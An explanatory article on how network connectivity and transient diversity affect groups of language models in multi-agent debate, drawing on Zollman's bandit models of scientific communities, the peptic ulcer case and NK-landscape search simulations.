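# Connectivity and transient diversity in debate among language models

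## What do connectivity and transient diversity mean for groups of language models?

Connectivity is the extent to which group members see one another's results. Transient diversity is disagreement that lasts long enough for a group to test its rival hypotheses and then gives way to agreement. Philosophers of science use both ideas in computer models of research communities, where who shares results with whom affects how often the community settles on the truth. Zollman (2007) found that in some contexts a simulated community is more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' experiments, but it takes longer to reach a correct conclusion.

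Since about 2022, AI researchers have been building groups of language models, the programs behind chatbots. Several copies of one model, or several different models, work on the same question, and a rule turns their answers into one. The designer must decide which members read which others' answers, the same choice of connectivity that the models of science explore.

### Why one model gives different answers

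A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the first token's probability rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

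One unlikely token sampled early in a calculation can change everything after it, so two runs of the same model on the same question may end with different answers. This randomness produces disagreement without researchers having to introduce it, but it also makes the effect of the network harder to isolate. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), a study of how language models in a network come to share a convention, ran its models at default settings with a temperature above zero. It proposes a controlled comparison at temperature zero as the natural next step, to separate the randomness of sampling from the effects of network and memory.

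### Three ways to get one answer from many

A simple arithmetic problem can illustrate the main procedures. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day? She has 9 eggs left to sell, so she earns 18 dollars. A model that leaves out the muffins will get 13 eggs and 26 dollars. A model that counts the 7 eggs she used instead of the 9 she sold will get 14 dollars.

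Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate their method with this question. Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Prompt one model to write out its reasoning before it answers, by showing it a few worked examples.
2. Sample many separate responses to the question.
3. Ignore the reasoning, count the final answers and take the most common.

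If five runs give 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the result is 18, the most common answer. The method relies on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, even by different steps, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. In the original tests, using 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of grade-school word problems. The method needs answers that a program can match against each other, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

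In the broad sense, an ensemble is any set of models or runs whose answers someone combines, which is why Wang and colleagues call their method a "self-ensemble". In the narrower sense, the members are different models. For example, if three models from three developers each answer the egg question once and return 18, 18 and 26, the vote gives 18. The hope is that models with different training will make different mistakes. Voting can't correct mistakes that all the models share, which researchers call correlated errors. If all three models forget the muffins, the vote gives 26.

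Unlike both of these procedures, multi-agent debate lets each run see the others' responses. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) introduced the version that most later work uses as its baseline. An agent is a running copy of a language model with its own record of the conversation. Each agent first answers the question alone. The procedure then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer that takes them into account. This step can repeat for several rounds; the usual setup has three agents and two rounds.

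Suppose agent A first answers 18 to the egg question, while B and C answer 26. A majority vote would then give 26, which is wrong. In the next round, B reads A's working, which subtracts the muffins, and may correct itself. If C does the same, the group ends at 18. But A also reads that B and C agree on 26, and it may switch to their answer. An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others hold a different one, even though no better reason has come up.

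Du and colleagues show debates that converge on the right answer, but they caution that the answer a group converges on is not necessarily correct. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a debate went well. They also report that prompts that made the agents more stubborn about their own answers led to longer debates and better final answers. This looks much like the benefit of slow agreement in the models of science, but the two may work for different reasons because the prompts did not change the network.

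Researchers disagree on what counts as multi-agent debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 papers and found definitions that differ on whether the agents must reach a consensus and whether a separate judge decides. Du and colleagues describe agents converging on a common answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, add a majority vote for when agents still disagree at the end. In this version, agents answer alone, read each other's answers and revise their own, then vote. It is the easiest version to compare with self-consistency because both end with a majority vote.

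### Who reads whom

A group's communication network is the pattern of who sees whose output. It can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each channel. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes the general version, in which a link lets one agent see another's output and may run in only one direction. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every link runs both ways, so two linked agents each read the other's answer from the previous round.

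Density is the number of links present divided by the number possible. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a network with *L* links has density

D = 2*L* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Six agents form 15 pairs, and a network's density is the fraction of those pairs that are linked. In the complete network, every agent reads every other, so all 15 links are present and the density is 1. In the cycle, the agents sit in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, which makes 6 links and a density of 6/15, or 2/5. Li and colleagues test these two networks and two with densities in between. Within each network, every agent has the same number of neighbours. The table also includes the case with no links, and the average path length, which is the mean number of steps along the shortest route between two agents.

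| Links among six agents | Density | Answers each agent reads per round | Average path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 (complete) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 | 4/5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3/5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 6 (cycle) | 2/5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no paths |

Self-consistency is the bottom row, because its runs share a model and a question but exchange nothing before the votes are counted. An ensemble of different models that only vote belongs there too. Standard debate is the top row. Voting and debate are therefore close to being two ends of one scale of connectivity, with sparse debate in the middle. The match is slightly inexact because debating agents also revise their answers, and an agent with no neighbours could in principle still reread and correct its own work. A fair test of connectivity has to hold the number of revisions constant.

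The size of the group matters too, because a density figure means little without it. With three agents, the usual setup of Du and colleagues, a cycle is already the complete network. The only sparser connected network is a chain, with two of the three possible links, so there is almost no room to vary density. This is why Li and colleagues settled on six agents. The density of a cycle is 2/(*n* − 1), so it falls as the group grows. With ten agents it is 2/9, even though each agent still reads two others.

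Path length matters because debates are short. Suppose the agents answer alone in round 1 and start reading their neighbors' answers in round 2. In a six-agent cycle, an agent's first answer can affect the agent opposite it in round 4 at the earliest, and only if the agents in between pick it up and pass it on. If the debate stops after round 2, each agent has read two of the other five agents' answers, whereas in a complete network it would have read all five.

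Most designers have not explored this range. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, 72.2 percent use a fully connected network. That figure includes debates between two agents, where the only alternative is no debate, so it overstates how often designers passed up a sparser network. Still, Motger and colleagues think full connection became standard by convention, with little systematic comparison behind it. Only 27.8 percent of the designs let different underlying models debate each other.

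### Disagreement that lasts, and then ends

In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Pérez Velilla, Werling and Smaldino (2024) credit Zollman with introducing the idea of transient diversity to the study of problem-solving teams in 2010. They use "diversity" to mean the variation among the solutions a group is considering at a given moment. We can track this round by round in a group of language models. Six agents might hold three distinct answers to the egg question at first, then two, then one. The important features are how fast the number falls and which answer remains.

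If diversity falls too fast, the group may drop a good answer before any agent has checked it. For example, four of six agents begin with the wrong answer, 26, and the other two switch to it after one round. After that, no agent's prompt contains the working that subtracts the muffins, and more rounds will probably not help much. In the extreme case, all six copies make the same mistake on the first try, so the group has no diversity to start with and the choice of network hardly matters.

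Too much disagreement also does harm. In science, it leads some researchers to keep using an inferior method after the evidence should have settled the matter. In a debate, if agents keep their first answers through every round, the final vote is the same as it would have been without the debate, and the extra reading and writing is wasted. Zollman, quoted in the online glossary Concept Cartography's entry *transient diversity*, says that diversity should last long enough to keep people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it hinders convergence.

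A sparse network is one of several ways to prolong disagreement. Pérez Velilla and colleagues also list more varied starting solutions, less frequent communication and a reluctance to adopt other people's solutions. These have rough counterparts in debate among language models: a designer can raise the temperature or mix different models, let the agents exchange answers less often, or write a prompt that makes them stubborn. The paper's general claim is that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution a group finally agrees on, but makes the group take longer to reach it. The claim applies only when the problem is too hard for one member to solve alone and the members agree on how good a solution is once they see it. The second condition is hard for language models to meet, since an agent that reads the answers 18 and 26 gets no score showing which is better.

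Another problem with applying the term to language models is that they can vary their wording without varying their opinions. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had groups of five agents discuss a false claim, then gave them the correction. When their responses had grown too alike, Arman asked each agent to find a distinct flaw in the consensus. Responses from Google's gemini-2.5-flash then became more varied in content, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. Yet in a sample that Arman classified by hand or by machine label, 94 percent of its responses after this request offered a new mechanism for the same false conclusion, compared with 24 percent for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. These are two small models and one kind of task, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The distinction between varied arguments and varied answers still applies, so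 a measure of diversity should count the answers agents hold and give less weight to how differently they argue for them.

### The question

Debate among AI systems also has an older use than the procedure of Du and colleagues. In an oversight debate, AI debaters argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge, either a human or another AI system, can correctly decide a question it could not have worked out alone. The debaters do not need to agree, but their disagreement has to last long enough for the judge to learn from it.

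Results from simulated scientists may not apply to either kind of debate. A scientist who favours a hypothesis runs experiments on it, so a community that abandons the hypothesis also stops collecting the evidence that might have vindicated it. In the egg problem, the question contains all the evidence from the start, so an agent that holds out for 18 keeps an argument in the debate but gathers no new data.

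The first question is whether a group of language models also reaches the right answer more often when its members see less of each other's work, and on which tasks. The second is how that should affect a designer's choice of links, number of rounds and mix of models, both in debates that solve problems and in debates that inform a judge.

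## Why can a less connected community reach the truth more often?

Unlucky results can make a whole community stop testing a good idea, and they reach more members when the community shares results more widely. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers. They already know how well the old treatment works, so they can learn whether the new one is better or worse only by testing it. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only the last two test the new one.

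Suppose the new treatment is better, but both testers get slightly disappointing results. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better drops from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody uses the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. The chance that both results are disappointing is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

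### Learning only by trying

Statisticians call this sort of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", the slang name for a slot machine. A gambler faces two machines with different chances of paying out and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Every play on the worse machine costs money, but a gambler who settles on one too early may pick the wrong one.

The economists Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, turned the bandit problem into a model of a group. In each round, every agent (here a simulated person, such as a farmer deciding whether to plant a new crop) does three things:

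1. It picks the option with the higher expected payoff, given what it believes at that moment.
2. It sees its own outcome and the outcomes of its neighbours in the network.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more probable the results are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The agents never try an option just to learn about it. They also ignore what a neighbour's choice might reveal about results they haven't seen. Bala and Goyal made both assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable and to isolate the effect of the network. The first assumption matters a lot, because an agent that occasionally tested the option it thought slightly worse could help the group correct its mistakes. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives a reason to expect too little of this testing. The agent that explores accepts a worse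 expected result for itself while the whole group benefits from what it learns, so everyone would rather leave the exploring to someone else.

In one of Bala and Goyal's examples, an infinite line of agents choose between an old option and a new one. Each agent sees its own results, those of its two neighbours, and those of five agents whom everybody watches, the "Royal Family". Suppose the old option succeeds half the time, and the new one succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is good and 40 percent if it is bad. The new option is in fact good. All the agents start with a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of between 0.51 and 0.69 that it is good, so they all try it once. There is about a 1 percent chance (0.4 to the fifth power) that all five royals fail. Every ordinary agent then sees five failures against at most three successes, its own and its two neighbours'. A surplus of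 two failures is enough to push every credence below one half, so the whole society permanently returns to the old option, even though the new one has just succeeded for about 60 percent of infinitely many agents. Without the Royal Family, the society ends up with the better option with probability 1.

### What the simulations found

Real communities are finite, and the Royal Family both adds links and makes a few agents far more visible than the rest. Zollman therefore simulated small groups with several kinds of network. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that he set the success rate at 0.5 for the old option and 0.501 for the new one. The agents know the old option's rate. They consider only two possible rates for the new option, 0.501 and 0.499, and start with random credences about which is correct. Zollman stopped a run when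 all the agents had gone back to the old option, or when all of them had a credence above 0.9999 that the new one was better.

He first compared the cycle, the complete network and the wheel, which is a cycle with one agent linked to everyone else. In 10,000 runs at each group size, the cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

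Zollman then ran every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and denser networks did worse. The only other measure that improved the prediction was how often an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, which also went with lower reliability. Inequality in the number of links made no difference, so the Royal Family's problem seems to be the amount of sharing, not the prominence of a few agents. In four of the five most reliable six-agent networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

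In 2010 Zollman published a version in which the agents no longer know either option's success rate and consider every rate between 0 and 1. Each agent's belief about an option is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible rates with two parameters, α and β. The agent's best estimate is α/(α + β). After *s* successes in *n* tries, α becomes α + *s* and β becomes β + *n* − *s*, so the starting values work like a record of imaginary earlier successes and failures. Frey and Šešelja report in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that, in the main settings, the better option succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and the worse one at 0.499, and each agent makes 1,000 pulls a round. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, the starting values of α and β came from the interval between 0 and 4, and each run lasted 10,000 rounds.

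In this version agents can get stuck in a slightly different way. Suppose an agent's first 1,000 pulls of the better option give 480 successes, so it estimates that option's success rate at about 0.48. If its estimate for the other option is higher, the agent switches. That estimate then settles near the true value of 0.499, while its estimate for the better option stays at about 0.48 because the agent no longer tries it. Only a neighbour who is still trying the better option can provide the results to correct that estimate.

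The cycle again did best, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. A new search through all networks of up to six agents also found that denser ones did worse on average. Rosenstock and colleagues call the cycle's advantage over the complete network the Zollman effect. They also show that it fades as the problem gets easier, so these results don't amount to a general case against communication.

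### How one bad result spreads

The 2007 version is simple enough to follow by hand. It helps to express an agent's credence *c* as log-odds, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is zero at a credence of 0.5 and positive above it. When an agent sees a batch of trials of the new option, Bayes' rule changes its log-odds by

(successes − failures) × ln(0.501/0.499) ≈ 0.004 × (successes − failures).

An agent with a credence of 0.52 has log-odds of 0.08. If a batch of 1,000 trials has 480 successes and 520 failures, the agent's log-odds change by 0.004 × (480 − 520) = −0.16, to −0.08. Its credence is then 0.48, so it stops testing the better option.

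With a true success rate of 0.501, a batch gives a result this bad, 480 successes or fewer, about one time in ten. The average batch gives 501 successes and raises the log-odds by only 0.008, while random variation is typically about 16 successes either way, or 0.13 in log-odds. A single batch is therefore nearly all noise, and agents must keep testing for many rounds to find the truth.

Suppose six agents are in a ring, in the order A to F, and A gets the 480 successes while every other tester gets exactly 500, which changes nobody's credence. Log-odds of 0.16 correspond to a credence of 0.54, so any tester below 0.54 who sees A's result gives up.

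| Agent | Credence before | After, complete network | After, cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Four agents were testing the new option before the bad result. In the complete network all four stop, and the group never finds out that it was wrong. In the cycle only A, B and F see the result. A and B stop, but C and D keep testing, and B still sees C's results. If C's next batch has 505 successes or more, which happens about 40 percent of the time, B goes back to testing, and A may follow later. The cycle gives the group more chances to recover, but doesn't guarantee it, because C and D could also have bad luck.

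Members of a complete network see more good results as well as more bad ones, but they all see the same results. Their log-odds therefore always move by the same amount, and the agent that starts out most optimistic stays most optimistic. The group gives up when that agent does. Lowering a credence of *c* to one half takes evidence that favours the wrong hypothesis by *c*/(1 − *c*) to 1. By a standard result in probability, the chance that evidence this misleading ever turns up is at most (1 − *c*)/*c*. This limit is 11 percent if the most optimistic agent starts at 0.9, and 85 percent if it starts at 0.54.

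The limit on the failure rate for six agents in a complete network, averaged over random starting credences, is about 19 percent. This fits Zollman's simulations, in which six-agent networks succeeded in roughly 80 to 90 percent of runs. In a cycle, the most optimistic agent faces the same limit, but testing can continue after it gives up, because other agents may have seen better results and may bring it back to testing.

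Zollman's measurements also support this explanation. He compared the complete six-agent network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results from the new option, about four times as many agents changed their choice in the complete network. When only one agent was still testing, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no testers left in the next round.

The same isolation slows the spread of good results, so sparse networks take longer to agree. In some of Zollman's comparisons, a small gain in reliability came with a large increase in time. He prefers the better-connected group when a quick answer matters more than a right one, or when the first guesses are probably close to the truth.

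### The condition behind the result

This trap arises only when agents' beliefs determine what they test and an option produces no evidence while nobody is trying it. Zollman points out that if his researchers were passive observers, data on the new treatment could still arrive after they had all lost faith in it, and they could change their minds. They could also recover if they learned something about the new treatment from work on the old one.

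In the 2007 version, agents can get trapped only in a wrong belief that the old option is better, because using that option gives them no useful data. An agent that wrongly favors the new option keeps using it and so collects the data that will correct the error. When the old option is better, agents in every network eventually agree on it, and they do so sooner in denser networks.

In his 2025 survey of the field, Zollman distinguishes search models, in which agents have to look for information, from models in which information simply arrives or the agents already have all of it and only need to combine it. Keeping several options in play helps only in search models, and only when the problem is difficult. In the models he reviews of groups that just combine their initial opinions, if all members start out equally reliable, the majority is closest to the truth when everyone has the same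 number of links. Both the cycle and the complete network meet that condition, so this result gives no reason to prefer the cycle, which is the sparser of the two.

### Stubborn agents

Zollman's 2010 simulations also preserved disagreement without removing any links, by making the agents harder to persuade. In the beta-distribution version, this means drawing α and β from a much wider interval. An agent that starts with α = β = 2 estimates a success rate of 0.5, then lowers its estimate to 0.480 after seeing 480 successes in 1,000 tries. An agent that starts with α = β = 3,000 also estimates 0.5 at first, but the same result only moves it to 0.497, because it behaves as if it had already seen 6,000 trials. Modellers call such starting beliefs extreme priors, where "extreme" refers to the agent's confidence in its estimate, which can itself be moderate.

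Zollman tested this with groups of seven, raising the upper limit of the interval. With limits of up to about 1,000, the cycle still did best. At around 3,000, the three networks did about equally well, but slightly worse than the best networks at either end of the range. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network became the most reliable by a wide margin.

The reversal happened because the complete network improved and the cycle got worse. In the complete network, one bad batch of results could no longer change every agent's mind at once, so rival options stayed in use long enough for the evidence to build up. In the cycle, the stubborn agents saw too few results to overcome their starting beliefs. Many of the cycle's runs reached the 10,000-round limit with the agents still divided, and Zollman counted those runs as failures. Either few links or firm beliefs can delay agreement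 by a useful amount, but together they can delay it past the end of the run.

How bad this is depends on the deadline. Frey and Šešelja point out that the reversal appears only because of when Zollman stopped the simulation. If the runs go on long enough, the stubborn agents end up with the better option in every network, because they keep both options alive until the evidence shows which is better. Zollman in effect replies that 10,000 rounds of experiments is an extremely long time, and a community that still disagrees by then has failed. Both points seem right. Combining the two methods can keep the group from reaching an answer while it is still useful, though it doesn't lead the group to a wrong one. This delay matters for any process that uses stubbornness or sparse links with a fixed number of rounds.

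### Stomach ulcers and the trouble with the standard example

Zollman motivated the 2010 model with a case from medicine. For decades doctors treated peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, mainly by reducing stomach acid. The rival hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers went back to the 1870s. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people in which he found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his staining method was poor at detecting the relevant species. According to the standard account, his study led doctors to drop the bacterial hypothesis for about 30 years.

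A few people kept believing that bacteria caused ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. The hypothesis revived only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as the main cause of the disease. To demonstrate this, Marshall drank a solution containing the bacterium, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

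The standard account of ulcer research closely fits the model, in which one misleading result reaches everyone, each scientist responds sensibly, and research on the better hypothesis stops. Zollman suggested that the bacterial hypothesis might have won sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of them had been too committed to their views to believe it. He added that a community both uninformed and dogmatic might still be arguing about ulcers today.

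Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much research into bacterial causes for Palmer to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and analysed the text of 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". Most researchers seem to have abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything against it.

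Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline of the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their findings. Cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, seemed to work as a treatment. Many doctors blamed stress or a supposed "ulcer personality", and by around 1950 a number of them thought that several causes acted together. Their situation was not much like the choice between two slot machines in Zollman's model. Researchers kept reporting bacteria in the stomach both before and after 1954, but thought they were accidental or a consequence of the ulcer. Some of the relevant evidence was therefore still arriving, but nobody saw its importance. Zollman's agents can't make that mistake, because they always interpret results correctly.

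The study covers only one database and one language, and software assigned the subject labels for 80 of the 186 records found, so the study may have missed some articles on bacteria. It also begins in 1943, so it can't show when the hypothesis lost support. An earlier misleading result might have spread too widely and had the effect that people blame on Palmer's study. Still, the standard account is right only if there was an active field of bacterial research in the early 1950s, and these articles show little sign of one.

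The model's mathematics doesn't depend on what happened in ulcer research, but the claim that real communities fall into this trap needs real examples, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement for the ulcer case will be easy to find. In a suitable example, a community would have pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it mainly because misleading results had spread widely, rather than because of prejudice or some other cause. They argue that when strong evidence appears against a good hypothesis, scientists more often split into camps than abandon it all at once. They also object to the mechanism itself, because a widely read study reaches more people who might notice its flaws as well as more who might believe it. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had already stressed the importance of using a silver stain to detect these bacteria, and Palmer cited their paper. Agents in Zollman's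 model can't find faults in each other's experiments, so they don't benefit from the criticism that wider sharing makes possible.

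## When does the effect appear, in other models and in experiments with people?

Sparse networks help simulated scientists only when the problem is hard for the group as a whole. Rosenstock and colleagues found this by rerunning Zollman's 2007 model with larger groups, clearer differences between the options and different amounts of data, at least 10,000 times at each setting. In one set of runs, ten agents each made 1,000 trials a round, and the old option had a success rate of 0.5. The cycle network did better than the complete network when the new option's rate was 0.501. Its advantage was less than two percentage points at 0.51 and zero from 0.525 upwards.

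### Easy problems and large groups

A short calculation shows why the advantage vanishes so quickly. Suppose the new option succeeds at a rate of 0.5 + *d*. In *N* trials, successes outnumber failures by 2*dN* on average, with random variation of about √*N* either way. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

2*dN* / √*N* = 2*d*√*N*.

At a success rate of 0.501, a batch of 1,000 trials contains more failures than successes about 46 percent of the time. This falls to about 25 percent at 0.51 and about 5 percent at 0.525. If five agents pool their batches at 0.525, the chance is only about 1 in 5,000. The complete network then has almost no misleading results to spread, so limiting communication to a cycle has little benefit.

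Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparsity can help only if the two options are similar, the group is small and each member collects little data per round. All three conditions make 2*d*√*N* small, because *N* is the number of agents testing the option times the number of trials each runs. Small batches also make agents reconsider their choice more often before they agree, because agreement takes about the same total amount of data whatever the batch size. A short unlucky run is therefore more likely to stop their testing.

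In large groups, sparse networks are much slower and only slightly more reliable. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle succeeded in 100 percent but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long.

A large group can also be too sparsely connected if it faces a deadline. In *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024), agents in groups of 3 to 96 chose between two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. Each agent tried one option per period, and accuracy was the share of agents who favoured the better option at a fixed time. After 2,000 periods, higher density lowered accuracy in groups of up to eight, while in groups of 12 or more, accuracy peaked at a density of about 35 percent. After 10,000 periods, higher density lowered accuracy in groups of up to 12, and the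 peak for larger groups had fallen to about 20 percent.

Networks with the same average accuracy can differ in how much a final majority vote would help. In groups of 48, an average of about 80 percent of agents had the right answer after 2,000 periods, both in the sparsest networks and in networks with a density of 78 percent. In the sparse networks, about 80 percent of agents were right in a typical run. In the dense ones, everyone was right in about three-quarters of the runs and everyone was wrong in the rest. A majority vote would therefore give the right answer nearly every time in the sparse networks, but it would not improve the results in the dense ones.

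Jonard and colleagues also rearranged the links without changing their number. They divided 96 agents into tightly linked clusters and then reconnected some of the links at random across the whole group. Clusters of 12 to 24 agents did best when about 10 percent of the links had been reconnected. Each cluster agrees quickly, sometimes on the wrong option, and the few outside links bring in results from clusters that chose differently.

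Rosenstock and colleagues have a more basic objection to sparse networks, which is that they help when good data is scarce, and it is odd to withhold data from people then. They prefer to make agents more stubborn or more willing to explore, or to require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. These remedies also stop a group from settling too early, but let everyone use all the results. Zollman's own simulations support the case for stubbornness, since firm initial beliefs made the complete network the most reliable instead of the least.

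### Agents that explore and agents that mislead

Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) tested exploration as a remedy. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the model, eight agents choose between a safe option that always returns 0 and a risky one that returns 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Each agent usually picks the option that has done best so far, but tries the other with a fixed probability. Agents in the cycle got higher average returns than agents in the complete network when they rarely explored, but lower returns when they explored often.

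In their own runs of this model, Rosenstock and colleagues used exploration probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35. If all eight agents wrongly favour the safe option, the chance that at least one tries the risky option in a given round is about 34 percent at 0.05 and about 97 percent at 0.35. At the higher probability, evidence about the better option keeps arriving even when nobody believes in it, so the group can't keep favouring the safe option for long, and extra links spread the evidence faster. Part of the complete network's lead probably comes from this speed, because the model's score is the average payoff over all rounds, which rewards early agreement.

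These differences also shrink on easier problems. Agents in the replication tried their chosen option 50 times a round. With a mean payoff of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, the average of 50 tries is below zero about one time in five, which makes the better option look worse. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, this almost never happens, and the choice of network matters much less.

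But the amount of exploration may depend on the network. Kummerfeld and Zollman fixed its rate in advance, whereas Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022), in *Experimentation in Networks*, modelled agents who look ahead and decide how much to experiment. An agent who can learn from its neighbours' successes experiments less, so total information falls as density rises, and a dense network of explorers works well only if something keeps them exploring. The agents' welfare is highest at intermediate densities, where the group both makes discoveries and passes them on.

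More links can also protect a group from dishonest members. Holman and Bruner (2015) added biased agents to a bandit model. These agents only want to win the community over to their view. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, better-connected networks did better in this setting. A likely reason is that an honest agent with few neighbours has little evidence to weigh against a biased neighbour's.

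All these agents share the results of their trials. *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!* (Angere and Olsson, 2017) uses *Laputa*, a simulation program in which agents share verdicts instead. Each agent has a degree of belief in one proposition, occasionally gets a result from its own research, and tells its contacts that the proposition is true or false once it is sure enough. Denser networks again generally made groups less accurate. But density could make groups more accurate when agents passed on only what they thought almost certain and didn't repeat themselves without new support.

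This problem differs from the one Zollman found. Laputa's inquirers keep receiving results whatever they believe, so a group can't cut off its own evidence by abandoning a hypothesis. Angere and Olsson blame "spamming", their term for the extra low-quality messages that come with extra links. If a colleague repeats a claim three times on the strength of one experiment, a listener who counts three pieces of evidence will become too confident. Density can therefore hurt a group that mostly trades opinions, but filtering out the repeats may work better than cutting the links. Filtering also has a drawback, since Angere and Olsson found a trade-off between accuracy and polarization.

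### Searching a rugged landscape

A bandit problem offers a few options with uncertain payoffs. Many problems, such as designing a machine, have thousands of possible solutions whose quality is easy to measure once someone tries them. Modellers often represent such problems with an NK landscape, borrowed from theoretical biology. A solution is a string of *N* choices, each 0 or 1. Each choice gets a score that depends on itself and on *K* of the others, and the solution's score is the average of these scores. With *N* = 15 there are 32,768 solutions, and with *N* = 20 more than a million.

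If *K* is zero, an agent can improve each choice separately and will eventually reach the best solution. When *K* is larger, the choices interact and the agent can get stuck. Suppose 000 scores 0.6, each of the three solutions one change away scores less, and 111 scores 0.9. An agent at 000 that changes one digit at a time finds only worse solutions and stays where it is. Modellers call 000 a local peak. The agent can leave it by copying another agent that has already found a better solution.

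Lazer and Friedman (2007) put networks of agents on such landscapes. Each agent copied the best solution among its neighbours or, if its own was already the best, tried changing a single digit. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, report that the complete network did worse in the long run than a lattice, where agents see only their nearest neighbours. Lazer and Friedman's best network in the long run was also the slowest and had the longest average path length, according to a passage that Angere and Olsson quote. Dense networks did best on simple problems.

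The result resembles Zollman's, but here every agent learns the exact score of whatever it tries, so no data is misleading. A fairly good solution spreads before anyone has explored variations on the others. Once every agent holds the same solution, the group can find only what it can reach from there through successive improvements.

Less eager copying prevents much of this. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) compared two communities of 100 agents that started with the same solutions and the same random network. Agents in the first community copied the best solution they could see, while those in the second copied a randomly chosen neighbour who was doing better than they were. The second community took longer to agree but ended with higher scores. As Wu added links, the first community's scores dropped considerably, while the second's stayed high.

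Wu's agents explored on their own between rounds of copying, and the "better" rule won at every setting that gave them at least one round to do so. The rule was less dependable when agents copied every round, because they left promising solutions before exploring around them. In mixed communities, agents who followed the "best" rule did well early and later benefited from the others' discoveries, so the "better" rule may be hard to sustain among people who compete.

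Networks can also be sparse in different ways, not all of which have the same effect. In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues used a landscape with a broad hump, which scores up to 0.85, and a narrow spike, which scores up to 0.95. Agents moved halfway towards the best hypothesis among their contacts, with a small error. The time to consensus roughly tracked the average path length, but whether anyone found the spike tracked neither path length nor how tightly the contacts clustered. Longer paths will probably slow a group down, but that alone doesn't guarantee a better answer.

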